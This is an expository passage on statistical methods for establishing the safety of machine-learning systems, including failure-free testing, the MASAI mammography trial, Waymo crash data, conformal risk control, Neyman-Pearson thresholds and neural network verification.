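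Suppose they want to show that the rate is at most $p^*$, which is higher than $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, a good system has a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and a bad one is only just above $p^*$, because those two are the hardest to tell apart. If the initial confidence is $\theta$, then after $n$ failure-free miles or hours the confidence that the rate is at most $p^*$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-p^* n}}$$

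If $p^*$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of that, developers who start out 90% confident reach 95% after about 76 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million the simple rule requires. If they start at 80%, they need about 159 million. If they start at 50%, they need about 300 million, which is more than under the simple rule.

The saving depends on where the initial 90% came from. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much to trust a development method that has succeeded in all of its first $k$ projects. With no prior knowledge of the method, the probability that it succeeds again is $(k+1)/(k+2)$, so reaching 90% takes eight successes in eight projects. But a project counts as a success only if its product met its safety target, and nobody can check that for a target of one failure in a billion hours. The formula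 also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, which is doubtful for a company replacing hand-written software with a neural network.

The method also assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and that the developers did not base their initial confidence on the same miles they are about to count. A single death reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero unless the developers have also committed in advance to a lowest plausible failure rate. Without that limit, the least favourable belief is that a good system never fails, so a death would show that the system is not good.

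For road deaths, good prior evidence could save years of testing. It helps much less with the airliner, where going from 90% to 95% confidence would still take about 95,000 years if $\varepsilon$ is again a tenth of the target.

### A trial that could count its misses

Testing can still be useful in machine learning. The Swedish MASAI trial settled an important question about breast screening because misses were common enough to count and the researchers had a way to find them.

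In the trial, standard screening meant that two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software rated each scan to determine whether it needed one reader or two, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with the software and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

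The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) defines these as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. The measure doesn't depend on the software's verdict, because a woman who finds a lump a year after a clear result goes to a doctor and the miss is recorded.

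HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases against 93. The researchers concluded that the software was *non-inferior*, meaning that any increase in interval cancers was smaller than a margin they had set in advance.

The trial did not show that the software reduces interval cancers. ecancer, which published the trial's press release, described a 12% reduction, but that is a difference of 11 cases, which could easily be due to chance. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

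The evidence for a lower miss rate is better, but it needs careful interpretation. epocrates gives a recall of 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.031). The miss rate was therefore 19.5% instead of 26.2%. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from a lower threshold alone. But judging by the published rates, most of the improvement came from finding about 340 cancers at screening instead of about 260, not from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women. Others might have surfaced after the two years, in which case the standard group had more misses than were counted. Interval cancers also include fast-growing tumours that were not yet present at screening.

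Random assignment makes the comparison persuasive. The two groups had similar risks, so the researchers did not have to estimate how many cancers the patients in the software group would otherwise have had. They also compared the software with existing practice, which misses about a quarter of cancers. But 53,043 women would be far too few to show whether the software makes a disastrous error once in a million scans. Even if no such error had occurred in the trial, the upper bound on its rate would have been about one in 18,000.

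### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had by its own figures driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel in five US urban areas through June 2026, about as far as Kalra and Paddock's shortest test for deaths. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 55, which implies that it had about three where human drivers would have had about 58. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, the chance of so few would be practically zero. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer crashes with any injury.

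The crash types show the same pattern. Fakti.bg's *Waymo claims its autonomous taxis are involved in 95% fewer serious accidents* lists reductions of 93% for collisions with pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. All three are statistically significant if the human benchmark is right. A reduction of less than 100% means there was at least one crash. If one crash is an 82% reduction, the benchmark predicted about 5.6 crashes, and the probability of one or none would be about 2.4%. With more crashes or a larger reduction, chance is even less likely to explain the result. The same reasoning applies to an earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, which compared 11 crash types and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

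These results depend on a benchmark that Waymo calculated, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached similar conclusions over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The comparison was difficult because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never mention to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the researchers judged that 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for a typical driver to report. That judgement could be wrong, but the error would have to be very large to eliminate a 68% reduction. For injury crashes, where there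 is less doubt about what people report, the reduction was 81%.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's test. But according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal crash reports include a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. Waymo may well have been blameless, but his death still counts in this comparison because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. Waymo (2026) says its own comparisons also count crashes regardless of who caused them.

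With one death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate for human drivers. The national rate is a rough benchmark for city taxis, since it includes rural highways and motorcycles. The large drop in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, because most fatal crashes would have counted as serious even if nobody had died. This inference from injuries to deaths would fail if the remaining serious crashes were unusually deadly.

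### How a good record loses its value

A safety record describes a particular program in the conditions where people used it. Companies change the program, and the conditions change as well.

A software update may fix one fault and introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix could make a system worse by any amount, so engineers can't assume that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. The only direct evidence of its reliability is a long run without a failure. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between its March and June 2026 totals. If it had installed a substantially new driving system at the start of that period, three months without a death would give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, over five times the human rate. Most updates change little, so the older miles still provide some evidence. How much depends on how similar the versions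 are, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software.

Medical software has the same problem over a longer timescale. The Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara, as Hall (2026) reported in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Recruitment ended in December 2022, and the main results came out in January 2026. A hospital that installs a later version has to either assume it is at least as good or monitor its own interval cancers for years to find out.

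The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on a small sample. Because of this distribution shift, an average over all the cities would be a poor forecast for a new one. Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Even if nobody has died there, by the rule of three those miles alone are consistent with a death rate up to about 30 times the human one.

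New conditions can also appear in a city where the cars already drive. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the crash record there had not revealed the problem. The human benchmark changes too. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and RAND gives 1.12 for 2015, so a car that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers ten years from now.

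A test can also omit an important type of hazard entirely. If one hazard in a thousand is a person in a wheelchair crossing at night, a random sample of 100 hazards has a 90% chance of containing none. Even a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance.

Searching for rare cases and adding them to the test is a good way to find faults. But the test is then no longer a random sample, so it gives the overall miss rate only if someone knows how common each type of case is on the road. There may also be a great many types. Suppose a detector misses 1,000 kinds of unusual hazard, each making up one in 100,000 hazards. Together they add one percentage point to its miss rate. A random test with 1,000 hazards will reveal about ten of these kinds. If engineers fix those ten, the detector still misses the other 990, which add 0.99 percentage points.

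## Statistical guarantees on the miss rate

A test measures the miss rate at a threshold already chosen, but developers who set a limit on misses need to find a threshold that meets it. The procedures for finding one use only the model's scores on cases with known labels, so the limit can hold even for a bad model, though a bad model will raise more false alarms than a good one.

Developers cannot guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% just by setting the threshold so that the system misses 5% of a sample of *held-out* hazards, which nobody used in training. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true rate of the error they wanted to limit was below 5% for only about half of them. A threshold that just meets the limit on one sample will often be slightly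 too high for later hazards.

### Ranking the scores of held-out hazards

*Neyman-Pearson classification* limits the more serious error and then makes the other as rare as possible. Tong and colleagues' procedure works with any model that outputs a score. For a hazard detector, it has three steps:

1. Set aside $n$ known hazards and train the model on the remaining data.
2. Run the model on the $n$ hazards and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
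3. Pick a position $j$ in the ranking, and raise an alarm for any future case that scores at least as high as the hazard in that position.

The guarantee depends on the choice of $j$. Let $\alpha$ be the limit on the miss rate, and let $s$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all future hazards will fall below. The true miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if the threshold is above $s$. Since the threshold is the $j$-th lowest score, that happens only if fewer than $j$ of the held-out hazards scored below $s$. Each of them does so with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, so

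$$P(\text{miss rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

Developers choose the largest $j$ that keeps this probability at or below $\delta$, the risk they will accept of breaking the limit. Nobody has to know $s$ or anything about the inside of the model. (If several cases can have the same score, the formula gives an upper bound.)

The most cautious choice is $j = 1$, which puts the threshold at the lowest score in the sample. The sum is then $(1-\alpha)^n$, and requiring it to be at most $\delta$ gives the minimum sample:

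$$n \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With 95% confidence, $n$ is 59 for a 5% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. The second figure matches the rule of three and again means screening about 3 million cases if one in 1,000 is a hazard. Tong and colleagues' algorithm also uses half the known hazards for training, which doubles the number of known hazards needed unless the developers have others to train on.

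With only 59 hazards, one odd or mislabelled case can set the threshold for the whole system. At the same limit and confidence, a sample of 100 hazards allows one miss, and a sample of 1,000 allows 38. System B from the earlier sections missed 5 of its 100 test hazards, so its developers would have to lower its threshold until it missed only one.

### A limit on the average loss

A detector can also be partly wrong. For example, software that outlines a growth on a medical image may miss part of it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that limits the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the system gets more cautious. The method extends conformal prediction, which dates from the late 1990s and outputs a set of possible answers with a chosen probability of including the right one.

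Let $\lambda$ be the level of caution, so that a higher $\lambda$ means a lower alarm threshold. For each of $n$ held-out cases, developers calculate the loss $L_i(\lambda)$, which is never more than $B$. They average these losses to get $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ and use the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

The second term on the left is what the next case would add to the average if its loss were the worst possible. To see why this works, suppose the developers knew the next case's loss at every setting. They could choose the smallest $\lambda$ that kept the average loss over all $n+1$ cases within $\alpha$. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have appeared is equally likely, the next case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss is also within $\alpha$. The developers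 don't know the next case's loss, but assuming the worst makes their setting at least as cautious as the one they would choose if they did.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on images of polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. An existing neural network estimated the probability that each pixel belonged to a polyp, and the loss was the share of the polyp's pixels that the software missed. They aimed for an average loss of 10%. They set the threshold on 1,000 images, measured the loss on another 781, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

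The average is just within the target, as the theory predicts. But if the results roughly follow a bell curve, the loss exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. A hospital draws only one calibration sample, while the guarantee covers the average over all the samples it could have drawn.

A 10% loss could also mean either that the software misses the edge of every polyp or that it finds nine polyps perfectly and overlooks the tenth. To limit complete misses, developers can set the loss to 1 when the software misses more than, say, half of a polyp, and to 0 otherwise. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate for whole images, which suits an alarm better than a limit on missed pixels.

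For a simple alarm the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{\text{misses}+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

A 5% limit then requires 19 hazards instead of 59, and a 0.1% limit requires 999 instead of 2,995. The smaller sample gives a weaker guarantee. If developers set the threshold at the lowest score among 19 hazards, the expected miss rate is 5%, but there is a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%.

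### From an average to a stated confidence

*Learn then Test* replaces the limit on the average with one that holds with a stated confidence for the threshold actually in use. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the candidate thresholds from the most cautious to the least.
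2. For each one, assume that its true risk is above $\alpha$.
3. Calculate a p-value, a bound on the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one under that assumption. For an alarm that missed $k$ of $n$ hazards, this is the probability of $k$ or fewer misses when the miss rate is $\alpha$.
4. Start with the most cautious threshold and keep going for as long as the p-value is no more than $\delta$. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

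Testing many hypotheses usually raises the chance that one passes by luck, but testing the thresholds in order prevents this. To approve any unsafe threshold, the procedure must approve the first unsafe one on the list, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The Bonferroni correction, a standard alternative, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 100 candidates, a 5% limit on the miss rate would then require 149 hazards without a miss instead of 59.

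For a simple alarm with closely spaced candidate thresholds, Learn then Test gives the same threshold as Neyman-Pearson ranking. The table shows each rule applied to system B, with 100 held-out hazards and a 5% limit.

| Rule | Misses allowed in 100 | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% | Hazards needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the limit on the sample | 5 | 62% | No minimum |
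| Conformal risk control | 4 | 44% | 999 |
| Neyman-Pearson or Learn then Test, 95% confidence | 1 | 4% | 2,995 |

Learn then Test also works for partial losses. In the polyp experiment, conformal risk control would allow an average loss of up to about 9.9% on the 1,000 calibration images, while Learn then Test with 95% confidence would allow up to about 8%.

Learn then Test can also handle several settings at once, and risks that don't fall steadily as the system gets more cautious. *CARE* (2026), which concerns medical summaries written by language models, uses conformal risk control to limit invented statements, because a single threshold controls them, and Learn then Test to limit omissions, which depend on two settings. Sometimes no setting passes the test, and developers then have to collect more data, accept a looser limit or improve the model.

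### Limiting the hazards among cases passed as safe

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) applied Learn then Test to language models that give a score for a yes-or-no decision instead of writing text. The decisions included whether to block a harmful message and whether to discard an irrelevant document. When the model was uncertain, the system blocked the message or kept the document.

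They compared three ways of setting the threshold, using 47 combinations of model and dataset and six limits between 5% and 50%. Treating the scores as accurate probabilities broke the limit in 42.0% of the settings where they could measure the risk. Choosing a threshold that met the limit on the calibration data broke it in 51.7%, and using Learn then Test at 90% confidence broke it in 7.8%. The test sets had between 250 and 1,050 cases, so some of these failures may be sampling error. The improvement came partly from approving fewer thresholds. At the 5% limit, Learn then Test approved one for only 10 of the 47 combinations.

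Messoudi and Mansar limited the *false omission rate*, the share of hazards among the cases that the system passes as safe. With base rate $p$, miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$, it is

$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The false omission rate can be very different from the miss rate. For one model on a set of prompts, 44% of them harmful, the false omission rate was 12.8%, and the published figures imply a miss rate of about 18%. The gap is much wider when hazards are rare. If one case in 1,000 is a hazard, System A, which never raises an alarm, has a false omission rate of 0.1%, so it would meet a 5% limit while missing every hazard. The limit works in Messoudi and Mansar's tests because between 44% and 67% of the cases were positive. A detector of rare hazards needs a limit on the miss rate itself.

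### The price in false alarms

A system that always raises an alarm satisfies any limit on misses, and conformal risk control uses the most cautious setting when no other setting meets the condition. A guarantee on the miss rate is therefore of little use unless the developers also report the false-alarm rate.

Tong and colleagues show how high the false-alarm rate can be in an example about forecasting mass killings by governments. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded the start of a mass killing in the following year. With the best of three models, they suggested a 20% limit on the miss rate, at 90% confidence, for political scientists willing to accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. At those two rates, the model would give 48 correct warnings and about 2,500 false ones. That many false warnings might be acceptable if a warning only prompts an analyst to read more about a country,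 but not if it triggers sanctions.

A better model can meet the same limit with fewer false alarms. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the amount of training data affects the false-alarm rate but not the guarantee, which depends only on the held-out sample. Developers can also take the limit into account during training. On the polyp task, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reduced the false-alarm rate for pixels by 23% to 42% on average, compared with applying the limit only after training.

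*Boosting* combines many weak models, each slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. Bressan and colleagues worked out when it can strengthen a guarantee that covers the two errors separately. Suppose a weak model keeps false positives below a share $z_1$ of all cases and false negatives below a share $z_2$. Boosting can make both errors as small as desired if

$$\sqrt{z_1} + \sqrt{z_2} < 1$$

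A system that ignores its input and raises an alarm with probability $a$ has a false-positive share of $(1-p)a$ and a false-negative share of $p(1-a)$, where $p$ is the base rate. Some value of $a$ keeps these shares within their respective limits, $z_1$ and $z_2$, whenever $z_1/(1-p) + z_2/p$ is at least 1. The lowest value of that sum over all base rates is $(\sqrt{z_1}+\sqrt{z_2})^2$. So if $\sqrt{z_1}+\sqrt{z_2}$ is at least 1, blind guessing can meet the guarantee at any base rate, and combining blind guesses detects nothing.

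The condition allows models with very unequal rates of false positives and false negatives. If at most 0.1% of all cases are false positives, boosting still works when as many as 93% are false negatives.

The 2026 paper extends this result to guarantees that require a model to meet only one of several error bounds. Suppose that, depending on the data, a model has either no false positives and at most 50% false negatives, or no false negatives and at most 50% false positives. Boosting could strengthen either guarantee alone, but not the guarantee that one or the other holds. A system could meet this combined guarantee by never raising an alarm when fewer than half the cases are hazards and always raising one otherwise. System A meets it at any base rate up to one half.

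Boosting works only if the weak guarantee holds for every possible mix of cases and every input has one right answer. Camera images often fail the second condition. If a certain blurry shape is a child one time in ten, no combination of models can eliminate both false negatives and false positives on it.

### An average over every patient and road

A limit on the overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate in a small group. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, split polyp images into three groups by polyp size, with the largest 5% in a group of their own. They set a 10% limit on the average share of missed tissue. Ordinary conformal risk control met the limit overall, missing 8.3% on average, but it missed an average of 24.9% in the worst group. (The 24.9% is from their results table, but their text gives 31.9%.) The groups with larger polyps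 exceeded the limit but were too rare to affect the overall average much.

One remedy is a separate threshold for each group. On the polyp images, this reduced the worst group's loss to 9.8% with little downside. It worked badly on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken from cars, where some groups had too few calibration images. The area the software marked as possibly containing a given type of object averaged 51 times the true area, compared with about 3 times for the ordinary method. The 51-fold average varied widely between repetitions, but even a marked area ten times too large would be of little use to a driver or a braking system.

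Separate thresholds also require knowing which group a new case belongs to. Combes and colleagues grouped the polyps by true size, which a doctor doesn't know before finding the polyp. Developers can avoid the problem by applying the most cautious group threshold to every case, but then every group gets the extra false alarms that come with the threshold for the hardest group.

As a compromise, Combes and colleagues propose a single threshold that limits a weighted average of the groups' losses. They gave the largest polyps a weight of 65%, although these made up only 5% of the images. This reduced the worst group's loss to 11.7%, still slightly above 10%, because the limit applies to the weighted average and not to each group. The heavy weight also raises the maximum possible loss for a single image, $B$, from 1 to 13. With 400 calibration images, the term $B/(n+1)$ then accounts for about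 3 of the 10 percentage points allowed, even if the software misses nothing in those images.

Each group with its own guarantee on an alarm's miss rate needs its own minimum sample of hazards. Limiting the miss rate to 0.1% on each of ten road types would require 2,995 hazards per type, or 29,950 in total. If the rarest type accounts for only 1% of hazards, a random sample would need about 300,000 hazards to include enough of that type, which means screening about 300 million cases at a base rate of one in 1,000. This method cannot provide a guarantee for each patient, because nobody can collect 2,995 examples of the same patient in the same condition.

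To say something about a single case, developers need assumptions about how the data behave. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2025), in *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions*, define a safe region as the set of inputs for which the probability of safety is at least $1-\varepsilon$. If $f_S(x)$ and $f_H(x)$ are the probability densities of an input $x$ among safe cases and hazards, and $p$ is the base rate of hazards, then $x$ is in the region when

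$$\ln\frac{f_H(x)}{f_S(x)} \leq \ln\frac{1-p}{p} + \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $p$ and $\varepsilon$ both equal to 0.001, the right-hand side is zero, so an input counts as safe if it is at least as typical of safe cases as of hazards. If hazards are ten times more common, an input must be about ten times more typical of safe cases than of hazards. The shape of the boundary depends only on the two densities, and changing the base rate or $\varepsilon$ moves it inwards or outwards. Setting $\varepsilon$ to $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the cost ratio, reproduces Elkan's rule for when to stay silent.

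The formula is a rearrangement of Bayes' rule, and the hard part is knowing the densities. Carlevaro and colleagues prove their result for a family of distributions that includes the bell curve. For other data, they approximate the region's boundary with a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier.

### When the cases change

Every procedure that sets a threshold from held-out data requires those data to resemble the cases in use. The hazards in those data must also come from a source other than the detector. If a hospital calibrates its software on tumours that the software found, the sample leaves out the tumours that the software missed.

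The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If an alarm is calibrated on hazards drawn independently from one distribution and is then used on hazards from another, its expected miss rate can exceed the limit by at most the total variation distance between the two. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind in *Conformal Risk Control*.

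The extra term can be far larger than the limit. *CRC-Screen* (2026) studies how companies that make DNA to order can recognise dangerous sequences. To imitate a new threat, it leaves a family of organisms out of the calibration data. It measured distances between 0.19 and 0.44. Even at 0.19, a 5% limit guarantees only that the expected miss rate is below 24%. The actual rate may be much lower, but the guarantee no longer ensures that it is.

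If developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can weight the calibration cases to match. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the condition for choosing $\lambda$ with

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,L_i(\lambda) + w(x)\,B}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \leq \alpha$$

where $w$ is how much more common an input is in use than in the calibration data, and $x$ is the new input. In the earlier example, where night driving rises from a tenth of the total to half, each of B's 10 night hazards has a weight of 5 and each of its 90 daytime ones about 0.56. Without the shift, a 5% limit on the average lets B miss 4 of the 100. With the weights, the threshold for a new case at night must be low enough to catch all 100. By day, B may miss up to eight of the daytime hazards but none of the night ones. The night threshold is so strict because ten examples are very little evidence about half of all driving.

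Weighting by inputs also assumes that the same input is as likely to be a hazard as before (the covariate-shift assumption). *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) does not make this assumption for scans from different clinical settings and warns that correcting only the mix of inputs may not be enough.

Developers can instead adjust the threshold during use. In a simple version, the system lowers the threshold by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ after each miss and raises it by $\eta\alpha$ after each hazard it catches, where $\eta$ is a small step size. With a 5% target, 19 catches cancel out one miss. After $T$ hazards and $M$ misses, the threshold has moved by

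$$\eta(\alpha T - M)$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't go far outside that range, because the system catches everything when the threshold is below 0 and nothing when it is above 1. Its net movement is therefore bounded, so $M/T$ must approach $\alpha$ as $T$ grows. This holds however the data change.

This approach requires someone to find out about each miss soon after it happens, and after a sudden change the system may miss several hazards before its threshold is low enough. That is tolerable when detecting card fraud, but not when a car is driving in snow for the first time.

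Repeated recalibration can also weaken a guarantee that was valid for a single use of the data, because each new threshold is another chance to exceed the limit on the miss rate. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) keeps the limit valid as calibration data accumulate. It can also allow for a shift in the data distribution, but only if the developers know the correct weights.

### Cases the system declines to decide

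A system can also abstain and send difficult cases to a person. Learn then Test can limit the error rate among the cases that the system still decides, though abstaining more often doesn't always reduce that rate. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 verdicts are wrong. If it abstains on 10% of the wrong verdicts and 40% of the correct ones, 45 of the remaining 615 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 5% to 7.3%. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which applies risk control to the reasoning of language models, shows that a guarantee can fail whenever a system abstains on a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones. Distribution shift can cause this by making familiar signs of difficulty misleading.

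The original conformal risk control method does not cover risks that can rise as the system gets more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which the expected loss is almost the maximum possible, whatever limit the developers chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such risks, including errors among the cases a system decides itself. Its results suggest that the original method can still work well on ordinary data. In an experiment that aimed to limit the share of marked pixels that were not part of a polyp, the original and modified versions gave almost identical results with 500 calibration images.

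Frequent abstention takes a lot of reviewers' time, and the guarantee doesn't cover their mistakes. Abstention also doesn't help if nobody can respond in time, as in Tempe, where the operator had 0.2 seconds. A system without a reviewer needs a cautious default, such as blocking the message in Messoudi and Mansar's tests, but applying it to uncertain cases adds to the false alarms.

Abstention and a cautious default don't help when the detector is confidently wrong, and an attacker may alter an image to try to cause such an error. The random calibration sample contains no images altered this way. To account for them, Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version of conformal risk control that replaces the loss on each calibration case with the worst loss that any alteration up to a given size could cause. Developers then have to find that worst case for every image, and a search can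 miss harmful alterations.

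## Proofs about a neural network

A search for the most harmful alteration of an image can overlook it, because there are too many alterations to try. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by at most one level gives more than $10^{1400}$ different images. A proof about a neural network can cover all of them without running the network on each one. It shows that the network $f$ maps every input in a set $X$ to an output in a set $Y$:

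$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For a hazard detector, $X$ might be all the images whose colour values each differ by at most one level from those in a known photograph of a pedestrian, and $Y$ all the scores above the alarm threshold. A proof then rules out a miss for every image in $X$. Ruling out false alarms requires a second proof, with $X$ defined around a photograph of an empty road and $Y$ containing the scores below the threshold. Neither proof depends on how often the images in $X$ occur, so distribution shift can't make either one false, though it can make them irrelevant if the new images lie outside $X$.

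### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks that researchers verify use ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The following network has one input and two ReLUs:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-0.5), \qquad 0 \leq x \leq 1$$

Suppose the property to prove is that $y$ is at most 0.8.

*Interval bound propagation* calculates the range of each part of a network from the ranges of the parts before it. The first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. The second has an input between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output is between 0 and 0.5. The smallest possible difference is $0 - 0.5$ and the largest is $1 - 0$, which gives

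$$-0.5 \leq y \leq 1$$

These bounds are correct, but an upper bound of 1 doesn't prove that $y$ stays below 0.8. $y$ could reach 1 only if the first ReLU output 1, which requires $x = 1$, and the second output 0, which requires $x \leq 0.5$. The calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on the same $x$.

Splitting the inputs at 0.5 and writing out the linear formula for each half solves the problem. If $x \leq 0.5$, the second ReLU outputs zero and $y = x$. If $x \geq 0.5$, both ReLUs output their inputs, so $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. Therefore $0 \leq y \leq 0.5$, and the property holds with a margin. The split alone would not have been enough, because plain intervals still give an upper bound of 1 for the upper half of the inputs. Another cut, at 0.75, lowers that bound only to 0.75.

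Linear formulas can also help without any split. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is at least $\alpha z$. Substituting this for the second ReLU gives

$$y \leq x - \alpha(x-0.5) \leq 1 - 0.5\alpha$$

A slope of 0 gives the useless bound of 1 again, but a slope of 1 gives 0.5, which is the true maximum. Modern tools carry linear bounds like this through every layer and adjust the slopes automatically to tighten the final bound.

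In a large network, even the best slopes often leave the bound too loose. The tools then use *branch and bound*. They split the problem in two, either by dividing an input's range or by treating a ReLU's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, and calculate new bounds for each part. They discard the parts that pass and split the rest again until every part has passed or they find a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the property. If the property above had been $y \leq 0.4$, an input of 0.45 would have been a counterexample.

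### The two errors of a verifier

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such properties. Like a hazard detector, it can make two kinds of error. It gives a false alarm when it fails to pass a network that satisfies the property, as interval bounds did in the example above, and it misses a hazard when it passes a network that violates the property.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the standard terms for avoiding each error. A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and *complete* if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete. An ordinary test is complete but unsound if people treat a failure to find a counterexample as proof that there is none, because it passes every safe network and some unsafe ones.

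Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, just as a detector that always raises an alarm never misses a hazard. Researchers insist on soundness but tolerate some incompleteness because a false proof is much more harmful than a failure to verify a safe network. That failure wastes computing time or forces a redesign, while a false proof can lead people to stop looking for a real fault. In practice every verifier is incomplete, since branch and bound may take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

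In the annual competition for these tools, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and "unknown" or running out of time scores zero, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. This is Elkan's threshold rule with a penalty-to-reward ratio of 15. An aviation regulator would presumably want a far higher ratio.

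### Ten days of computing for 45 small networks

Amodei and colleagues wrote that formal verification was often infeasible for modern machine learning. Eight months later, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of a prototype of the neural networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Engineers had originally stored the system's advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace the table needed less than 3 megabytes.

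Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such testing always leaves untested inputs between the tested ones.

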